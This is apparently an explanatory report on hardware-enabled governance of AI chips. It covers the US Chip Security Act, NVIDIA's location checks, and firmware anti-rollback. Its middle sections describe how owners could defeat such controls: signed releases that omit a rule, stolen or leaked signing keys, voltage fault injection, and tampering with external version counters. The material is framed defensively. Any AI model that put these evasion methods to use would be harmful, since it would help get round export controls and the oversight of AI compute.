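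The main attempt to put chip security into American law is the Chip Security Act. Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who has designed chips, originally planned a bill directing regulators to write rules for tracking chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. Republican congressman Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act on May 15, 2025, with Foster and six other members from both parties (U.S. Congress, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*) on March 26, 2026 (Congressional Budget Office, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026).

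That version asks for less than Foster's plan. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose writer disclaims legal expertise, quotes its main provisions. Within a year of enactment (180 days in the 2025 version), exported chips must have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether they have been diverted illegally. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which could use software, firmware or hardware, or consist of periodic audits at the customer's site. Stronger mechanisms are optional and might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment. The requirement applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it seems to leave out chips that are already abroad and stay where they are.

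The provisions that Rehman quotes do not mention rollback, minimum versions or compulsory updates. They do require reports of tampering, including attempts to "disable" or "circumvent" a mechanism, which might cover an owner who reinstalled old firmware. Anti-rollback protection would hardly matter if the Commerce Department chose audits. But if it chose a location check in firmware, it would need that protection whether or not Congress had asked for it, because an owner could otherwise avoid the check by loading a version without it.

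Industry groups have opposed the bill, and in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". NVIDIA's engineers may have been less doubtful. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster recalled in an interview published by MIT Technology Review in November that the reaction of NVIDIA's representatives in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that NVIDIA has called location checks in software "technically feasible to develop" and that prototypes already run on H100 chips. These claims are about locating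 chips and do not show that NVIDIA could make thousands of unwilling owners install new firmware.

On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI computing, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) describes the software as a tool that verifies the identity and location of NVIDIA products for BIS audits. It began a year earlier as a way for customers to monitor chip performance across their data centers, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026). Neither account mentions chips that stop working if a customer does not comply.

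In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the measures for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval the plan needed, and summarises the Chip Security Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring". As of December 4, congressional leaders had not released the text of the defense bill. If the text keeps the March wording, any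 duty to block old firmware will have to come from the Commerce Department's rules.

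## What could defeat the mechanism, and how soon could it be hardened?

A version ratchet fails to protect a rule if an attacker breaks any one of four assumptions: every signed release that the chip still accepts enforces the rule, only authorized people can sign releases, the chip checks signatures correctly, and the stored minimum version is genuine.

The damage from an attack depends on how many chips it compromises. Developers train leading AI models on very large numbers of chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* gives an example of more than 100,000 H100s. Removing the restrictions on one chip therefore achieves little, so Petrie prioritizes stopping attacks that an owner could repeat cheaply on thousands of chips.

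### A signed release that breaks the rule

In 2021, NVIDIA accidentally undid one of its own restrictions. Cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards, so in February the company limited how fast its new gaming card, the GeForce RTX 3060, could mine Ethereum. An NVIDIA spokesman said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's start-up code would prevent anyone from removing the limit. In March, NVIDIA published a driver for developers that removed it. The limit had held the card to about 25 million hashes (attempts at a mining puzzle) a second, and the new driver restored it to between 45 and 50 million, according to Notebookcheck's *NVIDIA attempts to close the stable door after the horse has bolted*. NVIDIA said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it, but people had already uploaded copies elsewhere.

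The card accepted the driver because NVIDIA's signature on it was genuine. Smith (2021) pointed out in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the driver also had no expiry date, so miners could keep using it indefinitely. Luck limited the damage, because the driver removed the mining limit only on a computer's main graphics card with a display attached, and it ran on Windows, whereas industrial miners mostly use Linux.

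Anti-rollback protection would not have helped, because every earlier RTX 3060 driver had the limit and miners were moving to a newer one without it. A driver runs on the host computer rather than on the chip, but signed firmware has the same weakness. Anti-rollback protection blocks a bad release only on chips that have installed the fixed one. Suppose version 8 enforces a rule, version 9 omits it by mistake, and the maker then releases version 10, which restores the rule and raises the minimum version to 10. A chip that installs version 10 will then refuse version 9, but a chip still on version 8 will accept it, and the owner may install it because it omits the rule.

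This kind of failure scales better than any physical attack, since an owner needs only a copy of a file. Petrie's main defense is to test every release thoroughly before deployment and have researchers from outside the chip companies try to break it. Developers can also prove mathematically that code meets its specification. Petrie and Aarne report in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) that NVIDIA appears to have done this for security code on its GPUs' control processors. Such a proof doesn't prevent a company from releasing the wrong file, but an expiry date limits how long a bad release remains useful. Petrie also expects a licensing check to be simpler to write than the mining limiter, which had to detect what kind of job the card was running.

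### A signing key in the wrong hands

Anyone who has the maker's signing key can write firmware without the rule and sign it. The signer can also give the file any version number, so it will pass the version check, and every chip that trusts the key will accept it. Petrie considers that an attacker might steal the key, or might get an employee to add a backdoor or produce a modified version. Someone who stole the regulator's key could issue unlimited licenses.

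If a signing key leaks, the chip maker can revoke it. *Automotive HSMs* (2026), a paper on the hardware security modules in cars, treats revocation as necessary because vehicles stay in service for more than 10 to 15 years. It also calls for a secure way to replace keys through remote updates. But a chip keeps accepting a leaked key until it receives the instruction to revoke it. A car's owner has good reason to install that instruction, while the owner of a governed AI chip may be the person using the stolen key.

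Preventing the theft is therefore better. For licensing keys, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends certified secure hardware, signatures from several independent parties, and different keys for different batches of chips. The same precautions would suit firmware keys, but the batches would have to be small. If a maker divided a million chips equally among 20 keys, one stolen key would still free 50,000 chips. Requiring several signatures stops a thief with one key, but the signers must also examine the code themselves to catch a flaw hidden by an employee. The keys also need backups in several places, because if someone destroyed every copy of a licensing key, the chips that depended on it would stop working permanently.

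An attacker might also try to calculate the secret key from the public one. RSA, a common signature method, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a very large number. The public factoring record stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026. On September 19, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with the help of the company's Claude model, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). NVIDIA's boot chain uses 3,072-bit keys. Factoring a number that long takes roughly 10^17 times as much computation as factoring an 896-bit one, according to the standard running-time formula for the number field sieve, the fastest published method for ordinary computers.

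The new factoring record came from adapting existing open-source software to run on GPUs rather than from new mathematics, so it does not make it feasible to break 3,072-bit keys. A much better factoring method or a large quantum computer could break them, and a chip with its signature method fixed in hardware could not then switch to a safer one. Ansari notes this limitation for secure hardware generally.

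### A disturbed signature check

An attacker doesn't need the signing key to use fault injection. They physically disturb the chip, for example through its power supply or with a laser, so that the signature check accepts firmware it should reject. According to Petrie and Aarne, disturbing the voltage is the most common physical attack on secure boot.

The attacker needs physical access to the chip, suitable equipment and skill. Attempts are usually unreliable, and each chip must be attacked separately. Whether the attack can scale depends on how often it works and on the time and money each chip takes. The main opponent in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* is a secret project with a $1 billion budget that wants to free at least 10,000 chips. If it spent the whole budget on tampering, it would have $100,000 per chip for 10,000 chips, but only $1,000 per chip for a million. An attack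 costing several thousand dollars per chip might therefore free enough chips for one large cluster but be too expensive to threaten controls on a whole country's chips.

A physical attack on one chip becomes more dangerous if it reveals a secret that all the others share. Makers can avoid this by giving each chip its own secrets, or by storing only public keys on it.

A chip can resist fault injection by repeating important checks and comparing the results, varying when the checks run, and including circuits that detect disturbances. NVIDIA says its recent GPUs have such defenses. Ansari is less confident and quotes a RAND report's finding that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Ansari also thinks that well-funded groups without state backing could carry out voltage attacks with equipment already on the market.

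### A false minimum version

An attacker can also leave the signature check alone and make the chip compare old firmware with the wrong minimum version. If fuses inside the main chip store that minimum, the attacker may need specialised laboratory equipment to alter microscopic circuits. Ansari thinks only states could realistically do this, and that doing it to thousands of chips would be economically implausible even for them.

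Rollback protection is easier to defeat if the counter sits outside the main chip, because the owner can then reach the connection between the two. In *Hello Again*, Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026) reported in November that weaknesses in external counters let someone with physical access to certain PCs restore old security data. Outsiders cannot tell whether this concern applies to the H100, because NVIDIA does not state in its product brief where the card stores its minimum firmware version.

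An owner may be able to stop the stored number from rising instead of altering it. Writing to some kinds of one-time memory requires a high-voltage supply, and *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* acknowledges that an attacker might disable a supply outside the memory. To guard against this, a maker can put the counter and its supply inside the main chip and have the chip confirm each increase before continuing.

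### How hard the owner will try

CNAS distinguishes between minimally, covertly and openly adversarial contexts in which a chip might have to enforce rules. An adversary here is anyone trying to get around the mechanism, including a company that merely wants to avoid a regulation.

A large cloud company under domestic law would often be minimally adversarial. It might reinstall old firmware or exploit a known bug, but it has little reason to take thousands of expensive chips to a laboratory. Ansari judges that existing techniques, including signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot, can in principle deal with commercial firms that attack mainly through software.

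Covert adversaries break the rules only if they expect to escape detection. Petrie and Aarne compare them to Volkswagen, where dozens of employees took part in modifying cars to pass emissions tests. An AI developer would probably involve only a few trusted employees, for fear of whistleblowers, and tamper with no more chips than it could plausibly report as lost. A state might manage an operation with hundreds of people. Chips need tamper-evident protection and in-person inspections to guard against either. The protection can be imperfect. People have reportedly defeated some Cold War seals, but Petrie and Aarne think doing so unnoticed across a large part of a data center would be hard.

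Detection would not deter an openly adversarial owner, such as a state that had abandoned an agreement and could assign thousands of experts to its chips. The chip would have to disable itself before the experts could bypass its rules. Protective cases that respond to tampering already exist for small cryptographic processors. Petrie and Aarne counted four products with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US security standard, and knew of no public break of any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device.

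AI chips are harder to enclose because they give off much more heat and need frequent maintenance. While training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, Meta had 466 interruptions in 54 days and traced 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware problems. Inspectors would need a way to tell repairs from tampering.

Smuggled chips belong with the openly adversarial cases because, although smugglers hide the chips' location, they don't need to hide damage to chips that no inspector will ever see. This is a problem for CNAS's first stage, in which only firmware enforces the licenses. Such licenses make sense as an extra precaution on sales already planned, but they are a weak reason to approve sales that export controls now forbid. CNAS wants the government to tie export permissions to each device's security features and to offer a public prize for finding flaws in the hardware security of current AI chips.

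### Thousands of checks instead of one

Secure boot concentrates its checks in a few places, so one successful disturbance may open the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across future chips, each of which would work as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block has a usage allowance of zero. It generates a random number.
2. The owner sends the number to whoever authorises use of the chip, who signs it to grant a license.
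3. The block checks the license against a public key built into its circuits and increases its allowance.
4. Each operation that the block permits reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing some small job that the chip cannot do without, such as routing data in the right direction.

An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the ordinary circuits around them. A disturbance that works on one block would have to work on thousands, which could run their checks at different times.

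The main design also doesn't need to store a minimum version or a record of used licenses, because each license is valid only for the random number that the block has just generated. Even after 36 trillion licenses, the chance that a new number would match an old one is about 1 in 10^25. The blocks check licenses in fixed circuits, so reinstalling old firmware would not remove the check.

Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 is enough once designers add detectors for disturbances and protect the cryptography against measurements of its power use. But even if each block needed four times as many, 10,000 blocks would use only 2% of the chip's transistors. The added protections seem more likely to raise the price and design effort than to make the idea unworkable.

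A thief with the authoriser's key could still unlock the blocks, and a design flaw could repeat in thousands of blocks that no update can repair. The paper therefore suggests mixing several designs on each chip, with different signature methods and some blocks that use no cryptography. The chip would also have to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, which might worry operators who keep their data centers disconnected for security. The basic blocks would not replace updatable firmware, because they control only whether the chip works. Enforcing a rule about what it may compute still requires something that can examine the computation.

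### How long hardening would take

Estimates range from three months to eight years, largely because they count different things.

| Source | Time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Petrie | 3 months | A proof of concept for licensing firmware |
| Petrie | 6 months | A more robust version of that firmware |
| Petrie | 12 months, at best | Deployment on new chips and chips already sold |
| Petrie and Aarne | 1 to 3 years | A tamper-evident enclosure that could fit existing data centers |
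| CNAS | 18 months to 4 years | Work by leading chip firms to achieve adequate hardware security |
| Petrie and Aarne | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Building protection into new chips and waiting for them to displace older ones |
| Ansari | 5.5 to 8 years | CNAS's development time plus 4 years for wide deployment |

Petrie's time estimates are short because the firmware would use security features that the chips already have. The estimates are rough guesses because the necessary chip details are not public. The firmware would also still be vulnerable to physical attack. CNAS's estimate includes the harder work of resisting such attacks, but it covers only the time until the technology is ready, when most chips in use would still lack it.

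Petrie and Aarne include the wait for old chips to be replaced. They allow 1 to 4 years to change all the leading chip designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years from the launch of the new generation until the old one is no longer useful for frontier development. The second period depends on how fast the supply of chips grows, and slower growth would lengthen it. When they wrote, the total computing power of installed NVIDIA chips was increasing about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, the chips in use at launch would provide about 11% of the total after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9 years, even if none were retired.

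If manufacturers started in December 2026, they would finish between about August 2030 and late 2034, based on the full range of estimates. Petrie and Aarne wanted protected systems ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, because AI developers might use the data centers built before 2030 well into the next decade. They suggest adding components to existing chips as a faster route, which might take 2 to 4 years if integration is straightforward. However, an attacker might find such components easier to disconnect.

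In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 governance mechanisms on a four-step scale. Anti-rollback protection was not one of them, but several would depend on it or do a related job. Ansari rated licensing built on existing features "near-term", meaning that it needs engineering but no fundamental research. A hardened version of this licensing and embedded off-switches were both rated "requires R&D", meaning that they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Remote disablement received the same technical rating, but Ansari called it politically "speculative" because many states would refuse to let others control their chips.

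Ansari also sees a deadline, because a few governments can require these features only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. China is investing heavily to end its dependence on those companies. Developing and deploying the hardware may take about as long as governments have left to require it.
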